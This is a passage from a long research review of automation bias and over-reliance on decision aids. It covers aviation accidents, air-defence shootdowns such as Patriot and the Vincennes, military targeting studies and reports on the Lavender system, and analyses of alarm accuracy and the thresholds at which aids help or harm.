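- On Air Transat Flight 236 in 2001, the crew suspected that the first signs of trouble were false indications. They later sent fuel towards a leaking engine, lost both engines and glided to the Azores.

In the last three cases, crews doubted or mishandled correct information. Poor monitoring of the automation may have contributed, but these accidents are not good examples of people following wrong advice. Air France 447 and Air Transat 236 have at least as much in common with the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. An error rate also can't be calculated from accidents, because investigators rarely study the flights on which a pilot caught a false warning or was saved by a true one.

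Mohrmann and colleagues tested pilots on a problem much like Air Transat's. Twenty working A330 pilots, in crews of two, flew a simulated Atlantic crossing in which the aircraft leaked 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second. The automatic fuel management also failed, which obscured the leak and forced the crews to look for the cause themselves. The researchers had invited the pilots to an "observation study" without telling them what it was about.

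Crews did better if they knew the fuel system well, understood its diagnostic procedures and had a suitable level of trust in the automation. The experiment had only ten crews and no control group, so it can't separate the effects of these qualities. But it suggests that distrust alone would not have helped, because to find the leak, the crews had to understand what the automation normally did for them.

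### AI assistants in cockpits and control towers

Most evidence from aviation concerns older kinds of automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still draws on systems without AI when it discusses automation bias in aviation, and takes its evidence on AI from other fields, such as medical diagnosis. It also notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Skitka's 41% and 65% may therefore not apply to an AI assistant in a modern cockpit.

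Air traffic control has strong reasons to adopt such assistants. In a doctoral thesis, de Rooij (2025) mentions a global staff shortage, growing traffic and environmental concerns. But most of the tools are not yet in regular use. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who leads human performance management at the Austrian provider Austro Control, told the magazine of the trade body CANSO that a few providers were using tools for decision support and for predicting traffic complexity in shadow trials and early operations.

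In a shadow trial, a tool runs alongside live traffic but controllers do not act on its output. Engineers can measure how often the tool is wrong, but not how often controllers would follow its wrong advice. Researchers therefore still need to test properly whether the older error rates hold for the new tools.

Some new tools also do more than the aids in the older experiments. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, for example, describes an air traffic simulation with a "conflict solver" that slightly changes the speeds of aircraft in conflict. The simulation includes a phase in which the automation malfunctions, so researchers are at least testing for over-reliance before such tools become routine.

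The older rates could be too high for controllers, who have more training than Skitka's students and work under stricter rules. They could also be too low, because controllers would have much less practice at catching mistakes. Skitka's aid made 12 in little more than an hour, and an assistant good enough for a control tower would make far fewer.

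## Do commanders and soldiers defer to automated advice?

Air-defence crews have to decide whether to shoot down an aircraft, sometimes in less than a minute. The US Army has given its crews computer support for decades. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes a system called Missile Minder that recommended which weapons to use against which threats. The Patriot missile system followed in the early 1980s, with such logic built into the weapon itself.

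### Laboratory targeting tasks

In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group saw only status information, which classified each aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown. A second group saw only a recommendation to engage or not, and a third saw both. Errors in this support harmed performance most among participants who saw only the recommendation, and least among those who saw only the status information. Having to work out the response themselves may have given participants a chance to notice the error, as with Sarter and Schroeder's pilots in icing conditions.

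Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman took this further in 2007 by also varying how often the aid was right. Their 18 participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units. Under time pressure, they had to choose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. The experimenters compared four kinds of support:

- An information aid listed the distances between units and left the choice to the participant.
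- A decision aid ranked every possible pairing of units.
- A second decision aid showed only the best three pairings.
- A third showed only the best one.

The aids were right in either 80% or 60% of cases. When they were right, participants decided faster than they did without help. When an aid with 80% accuracy was wrong, participants' accuracy fell more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. This larger drop occurred even with the decision aid that ranked every pairing, so seeing all the alternatives did not protect people as well as working from the distances did. At 60% accuracy, wrong output from either kind of aid made decisions worse, so the information aid was the safer design only when the aid was fairly accurate.

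Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied such findings to military command in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in command and control, because conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly accurate. But time pressure is also the main reason for automating. A crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile may do better with an imperfect recommendation than with a table of distances.

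Cummings also suggested that people may defer to a machine because they can then share the blame with it, and so feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, call this moral buffering. It matters more in war than in a control room. If this motive is strong, soldiers should defer most when a decision may kill civilians. Recent experiments allow a rough test of that prediction.

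### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system is the usual military example of over-reliance. Its radar tracks approaching aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. Kahn and colleagues describe two firing modes. In the semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. In the automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

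During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. In the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, so the battery's crew had not followed any bad advice.

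Accounts differ on what the operators decided. Cummings wrote that they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Confirming a wrong target is a commission error, while failing to stop an automatic launch is closer to complacency. A system that launches by itself is also not strictly a decision aid.

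The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found a chain of human and technical failures, and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Army guidance made the automatic mode the default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics also faulted the training for relying on rote drills. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although outside analysts later disputed how many missiles it had destroyed. Operators had thus learned to fire early and trust the system.

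It is less clear that the crews had a better option when they had to decide. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their battery lacked the communications equipment for a wider picture of the airspace. The students in Berlin could have found the truth with a few clicks, but this crew had much less to check the classification against. Their trust was misplaced, but much of the responsibility lies with the people who set up the battery and trained its crew.

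Hawley and colleagues also credit the automatic mode with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. A rule that made crews take longer to check every track might have saved the two aircraft but let some missiles through. As with airliner accidents, an error rate cannot be calculated from the shootdowns alone.

### Did the crew of the USS Vincennes reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot with Aegis, a similar air-defence system on US Navy ships. The Navy gives people a larger role. Several trained sailors help to identify each radar track, even when the system is in an automatic mode. But on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. In their reading, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the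 crew reported a descending military one.

The official account supports part of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the Navy's inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another mistake, about the signals aircraft transmit to identify themselves.

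| | The airliner | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Climbing | Descending, possibly to attack |
| **Speed** | Slow | As fast as a fighter |
| **Identification signal** | Civilian | Civilian and military |

The military signal was real, but most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield where the airliner had taken off. An operator wrongly linked it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer coordinating air defence accepted the military one because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds of signal.

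Aegis supplied evidence, some of it ambiguous, and people made the identification, so it is an overstatement to say that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. The system's altitude and speed data were right, but there is no sign that anyone read "climbing" and concluded that the computer was wrong. The inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment".

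The crew were under great stress because they were fighting Iranian boats and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Their mistake resembles that of the Berlin students who reported a normal nitrogen flow because the aid's diagnosis implied one, but the crew's expectation came from the situation. "Algorithm aversion" describes the mistake poorly, because it involves knowing what an aid advises and rejecting it.

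Crews need evidence of a sound system's accuracy if they distrust it, but a clearer display if they misread it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected changes to the devices that show critical information about approaching targets, as well as psychological testing of Aegis operators.

### Israeli personnel and simulated air strikes

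The Patriot and Vincennes crews judged radar tracks. Newer systems also search intelligence data for people and buildings to attack. Many writers on law and ethics assume that officers will simply approve what these systems recommend. Few researchers had tested soldiers on such decisions, although survey experiments at West Point and in nine countries looked at related questions.

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

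*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than a machine. The gap was especially wide when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Moral buffering predicts the opposite. If participants had wanted to shift some of the blame to a machine, they should have relied on it most when civilians were likely to die.

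More detailed information removed the gap. According to a reader's comment on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the second experiment added three items of source data to each scenario, so participants could see some of the grounds for a recommendation. The abstract concludes that such explanations reduce aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. The closed gap supports the first conclusion more directly than the second, because an explanation can make a recommendation more acceptable whether or not the recommendation is right.

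Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but that it is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that it compares responses to human and automated advice. If, hypothetically, officers approved 90% of strikes proposed by people and 80% of identical strikes proposed by a system, they would be showing a preference for human advice but might still be accepting far too much from both. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to know which strikes were mistakes and whether participants could have found out.

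Refusing a strike may be the right decision when it threatens many civilians and its basis is unclear, so the result is not quite algorithm aversion in the sense of rejecting good advice. The study does show that Israeli personnel did not give the system special authority merely because it was a computer, which is evidence against the simplest version of the fear that officers will defer to machines.

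### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Every decision in the Australian study by Dobos and colleagues had a right answer. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. They could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

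In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had correct or incorrect labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects in video. The labels described what was on the screen but did not recommend whether to shoot.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but what the stranger was carrying often did. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer footage of the first series, the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, so their failure to help can't be explained by the cadets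 already seeing everything they needed.

In the second series, the cadets made the right decision about 95% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The estimates are also imprecise. Even in the most precise analysis, by the usual approximation, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or lowered them by about a third, so an effect large enough to matter in combat could have gone undetected.

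Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes more than the software, and note that they had told the cadets in advance that labels could be wrong. The cadets had a further reason to ignore the labels, because the study balanced correct and incorrect ones. Software that is wrong about half the time on a choice between two possibilities is no better than a coin toss. The cadets may have missed some good advice, but it was sensible to give the software little weight. The result is weak evidence about how they would treat a system that was right 95% of the time.

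The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves on video. An officer reviewing a name on a target list may have nothing comparable to look at, and may depend on intelligence that a computer has already selected and summarised. In that case, confidence in their own eyes would not protect the officer from over-relying on the advice.

### Reports from Gaza and Iran

Accounts of real operations describe much less resistance to automated advice. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. At one point it reportedly listed up to 37,000 people as potential targets.

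The officers said that the army knew Lavender was right about only 90% of the people it identified as militants. They still spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. If the 90% applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would have caught very few of these errors, because men can also be wrongly identified as militants.

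The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, a September 2026 article in The Jerusalem Post, reports the military's position that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that a limit on acceptable civilian deaths never amounts to automatic approval. The article adds that in some cases the air force redirected missiles in flight because civilians had appeared near the target.

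An account in the NZ Herald also describes human review, in which an intelligence analyst vets the recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. However, a lawyer who examines whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and a pilot who watches for people near the building may both assume that the target has been correctly identified as a militant. The officers' accounts concern that identification, so they could be true even if the later reviews were careful.

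Others infer the quality of review from the number of strikes. Ben Daniel's strongly argued commentary, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. That is about 430 a day, and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. He argues that when officers can approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals little about who is being killed or why. The total suggests that reviewers were under a lot of pressure, but we can't tell from it how long each review took, because many teams may have worked in parallel and Lavender was only one source of targets.

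Similar concerns followed the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Shereshevsky mentions reports that AI-based systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations there. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning concerned the pace of targeting and did not include a count of how often officers accepted wrong recommendations.

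### How the experiments and the reports could both be right

Officers in an experiment can take their time over a strike and refuse it without blame, but in war their superiors may want more targets. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the Gaza war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000. Officers under such pressure might approve names quickly even if they had little faith in the system that produced them.

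Anger can have a similar effect. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* on Schneier's blog, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Approval therefore depends partly on how much a person wants to strike, and a war can change that for a whole army at once. An experiment that compares advisers under calm conditions could correctly find that people prefer human advice but provide little evidence of how many strikes they would approve in combat.

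The number of decisions also affects how closely people can check automated advice. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year, and an AI system generates 50 a day. A team reviewing one target at a time would have more than two working days for each of the analysts' targets, but less than ten minutes of an eight-hour shift for each of the system's. Unless the army adds reviewers as fast as the system adds targets, even sceptical reviewers will have to spend less time on each one.

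People may also check an aid less after long use, because they pay less attention to one that keeps being right. The Australian cadets made only 12 decisions and saw wrong labels throughout, so their caution may be typical of soldiers who are new to a system. The reported approvals in Gaza may be typical of soldiers who have used one for a long time.

Officers in Gaza also had an accuracy figure to rely on. According to the *+972* report, the army authorised wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correct. Someone who meets an unfamiliar system in an experiment has no such figure, and may reasonably prefer a human intelligence officer, whose work they know something about.

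But a known accuracy figure makes the Gaza reports harder to classify as over-reliance. An officer who correctly believes that the system is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust. If the officer then approves every name, about one approval in ten will be wrong, even though the officer has not overestimated the system. The error rate would reflect a decision, by the officer or by superiors, about how many wrongly identified people the army would accept killing. Rules or training about automation bias would not change that decision.

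The approvals could still count as over-reliance if the officers did not look at other intelligence available to them. That seems likely if the accounts are accurate, since nobody could consult much evidence in 20 seconds. To confirm it, an investigator would need to know what evidence each officer could have seen, how long it would have taken to read and whether the person was in fact a militant. Approval times alone do not provide this information, and neither do approval rates in an experiment.

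A better test would combine the Israeli replica with the Berlin design. Officers would review a long series of correct recommendations under realistic time pressure, with the underlying intelligence a few clicks away, and then receive one that the intelligence contradicts. A second group would judge the same cases without the system. Researchers could then count the wrong strikes that officers approved because of the system and the correct recommendations they rejected.

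## How does the accuracy of the advice change reliance on it?

The more often an aid is right, the less reason its users have to check it and the less practice they get at catching its errors. If an aid gives an operator 20 diagnoses a shift and is 90% accurate, about two will be wrong every shift. At 99.9% accuracy, about one will be wrong every 50 shifts, and the operator may have stopped checking by the time it appears.

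A more accurate aid is usually safer, even if people follow more of its errors. How often they act on wrong advice depends on both the aid's error rate and the share of its errors that they follow. If an aid is right 90% of the time and people follow 20% of its errors, they act on wrong advice in 2% of cases. If the aid improves to 99% and they now follow 80% of its errors, the figure falls to 0.8%. High accuracy becomes a problem mainly when an organisation assumes that its operators will keep catching errors at the old rate. In this example, the share they catch falls from 80% to 20%.

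### Steady automation gets less attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participants were supposed to notice. Its accuracy stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

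After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant systems were poor throughout, which suggests that people stop watching a consistent system even when it isn't very good.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, however accurate the automation was. This fits the view that complacency depends on how people divide their attention between tasks, and counts against the common claim that humans are simply bad at monitoring machines.

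The timing of errors also affects how people judge an aid. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people drive a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning. The errors came throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second. People thought the aid was less accurate and trusted it less when its errors were more recent, so they can judge two aids differently even when the aids have the same average accuracy.

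### Is an aid below 70% accuracy worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find the accuracy below which people do worse with an imperfect diagnostic aid than without one. They scored each of 35 comparisons from 16 studies as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of accuracy. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at an accuracy of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

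The figure became a rule of thumb. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of tank gunners, cites it and notes that operators often ignore alerts from less accurate systems.

The evidence for this rule is weak. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the original set. They measured the size of each effect instead of whether it reached significance. On their fitted line, the effect was zero at 65% accuracy, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

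Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without them, there would have been no crossover from harm to benefit to estimate. Aids of similar accuracy also had very different effects. In a laboratory search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations, a very large effect. In a simulated drone mission, where people had several jobs at once, aids that were right 64% of the time made performance worse.

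One threshold is unlikely to fit every task. When a person chooses between two possibilities, an aid with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. In the space capsule, which could develop nine faults, a random guess would be right about 11% of the time, so an aid with 60% accuracy would be much better than guessing. But it would be little help to students who could already diagnose 91% of the faults by themselves.

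Both syntheses also left out studies in which people could not see the raw data or did not know that the aid could make mistakes. They therefore don't show whether the 70% rule holds for an officer who has only the aid's report of a target, or for a user who thinks the aid is perfect.

Rein and colleagues wanted an accuracy threshold for judging Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Whether the program passed depended on whether they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored as a success. Its accuracy was above the top of their confidence interval when they did and below the bottom when they didn't. The ignored pairs included aircraft more than 20 nautical miles apart, which are easy to ignore correctly.

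### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

The same difficulty affects any alarm for a rare event, because nearly all of its correct outputs are silences. What the operator needs to know when an alarm goes off is how likely it is to be true, and overall accuracy does not answer that. Bayes' rule does:

share of alarms that are true = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks at which a fault is present, h is the chance that the alarm goes off when there is a fault, and f is the chance that it goes off when there is none.

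An alarm that catches 99% of faults and goes off at 1% of fault-free checks is 99% accurate, however common faults are. If a fault is present at one check in 1,000, then 100,000 checks will include 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also go off at 1% of the other 99,900 checks, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, will be true.

| How often a fault is present | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of a fault when the alarm is silent |
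|---|---|---|
| **1 check in 10** | 92% | about 1 in 900 |
| **1 check in 100** | 50% | about 1 in 9,800 |
| **1 check in 1,000** | 9% | about 1 in 99,000 |
| **1 check in 10,000** | 1% | about 1 in 990,000 |

If the fault is rare, a well-informed operator would doubt this alarm when it sounds but trust it almost completely when it is silent, so a single trust rating cannot measure both attitudes.

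Designers can make an alarm less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more faults. Suppose the false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, but the alarm now misses one fault in five. If there is one fault in every 1,000 checks, the share of alarms that are true rises from 9% to 44%.

It can be worth responding to an alarm even if it is usually false. In the example, the alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, so there are about ten false alarms for every true one. Checking every alarm is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, as it obviously is for a possible engine fire.

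An aid can be highly accurate overall and still miss most of the events it is meant to detect, as in a study by Hitchcock and others that Rein and colleagues analysed. In one condition, the aid was right 95% of the time, but it caught only 40% of the events and only 40% of its alerts were true. Those figures imply that events made up about 4% or 5% of cases, so an alarm that never went off would have been right about as often. Students still did better with the aid than without it.

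### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting because a warning came) from reliance (not acting because none came). This distinction implies that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

In a 2003 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, which Sanchez describes, two equally accurate alarms harmed different parts of the job. Participants steered a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. In two of the groups, an alarm for the gauges was right 67% of the time, but all its errors were false alarms in one group and misses in the other. People who got false alarms detected fewer system failures than people whose alarm missed failures, and fewer than people with no alarm. People whose alarm missed failures did worse at finding targets, probably because they kept looking back at the gauges.

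Driving experiments are less consistent. In one by Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin, people drove faster with a collision warning that gave many false alarms than with one that missed many obstacles. They had some reason to, since a warning that goes off too easily is unlikely to miss many obstacles. But Maltz and Shinar found that false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily and that misses had no significant effect on their driving.

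Dixon, Wickens and McCarley then found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. They suggested that false alarms had lowered people's trust in the whole system. In the figures that Rein and colleagues extracted from this study, two alarms were right 60% of the time. One never gave a false alarm but missed four faults in five, and it had no significant effect on performance. The other caught every fault but also went off in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong. It lowered performance by more than two standard deviations, which accounts for part of the harm behind the 70% rule.

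The Army researchers suspected that differences between people might explain some of the conflicting results, because someone who switches attention easily may cope better with one kind of error than the other.

How people respond to false alarms also depends heavily on whether they can check if an alarm is true. The best-known effect of false alarms is the "cry-wolf effect", in which people start to ignore true alarms as well. Sanchez points out that in most experiments on this effect, participants could not verify an alarm, so they could express mistrust only by ignoring it. In studies where people could verify alarms, they seldom ignored them and instead spent more time and effort looking at other information. This is much better than ignoring alarms, although a busy operator may not have the time.

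### Students who had seen the alarm fail

If people can distrust an alarm's warnings and its silences separately, they may also distrust one function of an aid and not another. Bahner and colleagues tested this with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. Their aid in the capsule simulator both announced and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that it could fail, and for half of the students it failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

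In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. While the aid was silent, students who had seen it miss faults in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 among those who had only been warned that it might fail. They overlooked the first fault the aid missed in 18% of cases, compared with 80% for the other group. The warning alone had evidently left most students unprepared.

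Students who had seen the aid miss faults were no more careful about its diagnoses than those who had not. Both groups checked on average only 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier Berlin experiment, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm.

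Students who followed the wrong diagnosis were no more likely than the others to overlook the faults that the automated aid missed. The two kinds of error seem fairly separate, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

It is sensible for users to judge an aid's functions separately. An aid whose alarm misses faults may still give excellent diagnoses, and a person who gave up on both would lose good advice. But the students could not have known that the diagnoses deserved more trust than the alarm, since the warning covered the whole aid. People also do not always separate functions in this way. In a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

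### Accurate aids that people use too little

In the capsule, a student who doubted the aid could find the right answer by looking at the gauges. In other tasks, people's own evidence is as uncertain as the aid's, and they can then give very accurate advice too little weight.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The split was only 52% to 48%, so people could not be sure of the answer even if they looked carefully. An aid gave them advice that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared people's results with seven mathematical models of how two imperfect judges might combine their opinions.

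A simple example for some of these models is a hypothetical person who is right 80% of the time alone and whose errors are independent of the aid's.

- If the person settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will be right 86.5% of the time.
- If they always follow the aid, they will be right 93% of the time.
- If the aid also reports how strong its evidence is and the person gives both opinions their ideal weight, they will be right about 95.5% of the time.

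The participants performed well below the ideal. Their results were closest to those of the two least efficient of the seven models. It made little difference whether the aid gave only an answer or also indicated how strong its evidence was.

Earlier studies found that people give some weight to an aid's answer, and more when the aid is more accurate, but less than they should. This helps to explain why a person and an aid together often do worse than the aid alone. It also limits what the capsule experiments can prove about over-reliance. Students who overruled the capsule aid after reading the gauges had good grounds, whereas people who overrule the dot-counting aid on a hunch will usually be wrong.

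### How serious must a rare error be?

The figures Manzey and colleagues report from their capsule experiment are enough to weigh an aid's benefits against the harm from its rare error, although their paper does not include this calculation.

| | With an aid | Without an aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnoses on the 18 faults the aid got right** | 18 × 100% = 18.0 | 18 × 91% = 16.4 | 1.6 more |
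| **Correct diagnoses on the one fault it got wrong** | 24 ÷ 42 = 0.57 | 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93 | 0.36 fewer |

With the aid, students made on average about 0.357 fewer correct diagnoses on the nineteenth fault and about 1.62 more on the others. The aid would therefore have done net harm only if a mistake on the nineteenth fault mattered more than about 4.5 times (1.62/0.357) as much as a mistake on one of the others.

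The break-even figure is rough, mainly because the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis varied so much between experiments. It would be about 2.4 if 75% had followed it, as in one Berlin study, and nearly 12 if 21% had, as in another.

The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The aided students got all 18 of the ordinary faults right, when the published figure is "about 100%".
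- Mistakes on the ordinary faults are all equally serious.
- Speed and workload don't matter, although the aid improved both.
- The nineteenth fault stands for every error the aid will ever make. It was the first error most students had seen, and they would probably have caught more of the later ones.

On the same assumptions, if all mistakes mattered equally, the aid would do as much good as harm at an accuracy of about 80%. This threshold is higher than the 70% rule because these students were so good without help. In practice, students who got wrong advice on one fault in five would surely have checked more, so an aid with 80% accuracy would probably still have helped them somewhat.

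In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair order means a few more minutes of manual control, whatever the fault, so the aid was clearly worth having. That may not be true in a real plant, where an aid built from experience of common faults is most likely to fail in an accident that nobody foresaw. A mistake then could easily be hundreds of times worse than one on a blocked valve.

### How much checking is enough?

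If errors are rare and checking takes effort, operators may be right to check less than they could. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator cannot watch several instruments at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes miss something. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that the real one looked less often. The Berlin researchers' lists of relevant and necessary readings came from this idea.

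For a single piece of advice, the reasoning is simple. A check is worth making when

(1 − a) × q × L > c

where a is the aid's accuracy, q is the chance that the check reveals an error, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always reveals an error, and a wrong repair costs three minutes. With an aid that is wrong once in 19 times, each check saves an average of 9.5 seconds and costs ten. If time were all that mattered, a student who skipped it would lose nothing. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, a check would save less than two seconds. But if a wrong repair could kill the crew, ten seconds would be a bargain at either level of accuracy.

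Checking a very accurate aid less often can be reasonable, but it is a sign of a problem when the possible loss is large or when the person making the decision does not bear that loss. For example, a plant operator spends ten seconds on every check, while the people living nearby bear most of the risk if the operator skips it.

Monitoring a system over time is harder to analyse than checking one diagnosis, and the effect of accuracy can differ. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a mathematical model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task was automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same whether the automation was accurate or not. By this standard, people with constantly accurate automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time,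 whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient. Poor detection of failures, the usual evidence for complacency, may therefore have had another cause in that experiment.

In a 2012 conference paper summarised in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators as weighing a lower workload against the risk of failure as they perceive it. To do this, they need some idea of how often the aid is wrong. Experience can make failure seem less likely even when the actual risk has not changed.

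A short run of successes is also much weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. An aid that is right only 85% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 18 diagnoses in a row right, so after the first 18 faults, the students in Berlin could not have ruled out that their aid was wrong about once in every seven cases. To be equally confident that an aid is wrong less than 1% of the time, a user would have to see about 300 correct diagnoses in a row and check every one.

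## Does more automated support lead to more over-reliance?

An aid that does more of the work may be riskier than a simpler one, even if both are equally accurate. Someone who only has to confirm a repair has less reason to read the gauges than someone who has to decide which repair to make. Many researchers therefore expect a higher degree of automation to make routine work faster, more accurate and less tiring, but to make performance fall further when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

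The hypothesis covers more than over-reliance. Some people do badly after the automation fails because they believed its wrong output, and others because they had lost track of the system or were out of practice at working by hand. Most experiments do not separate these causes.

### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. This method cannot rank an aid that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the experiments included such a pair.

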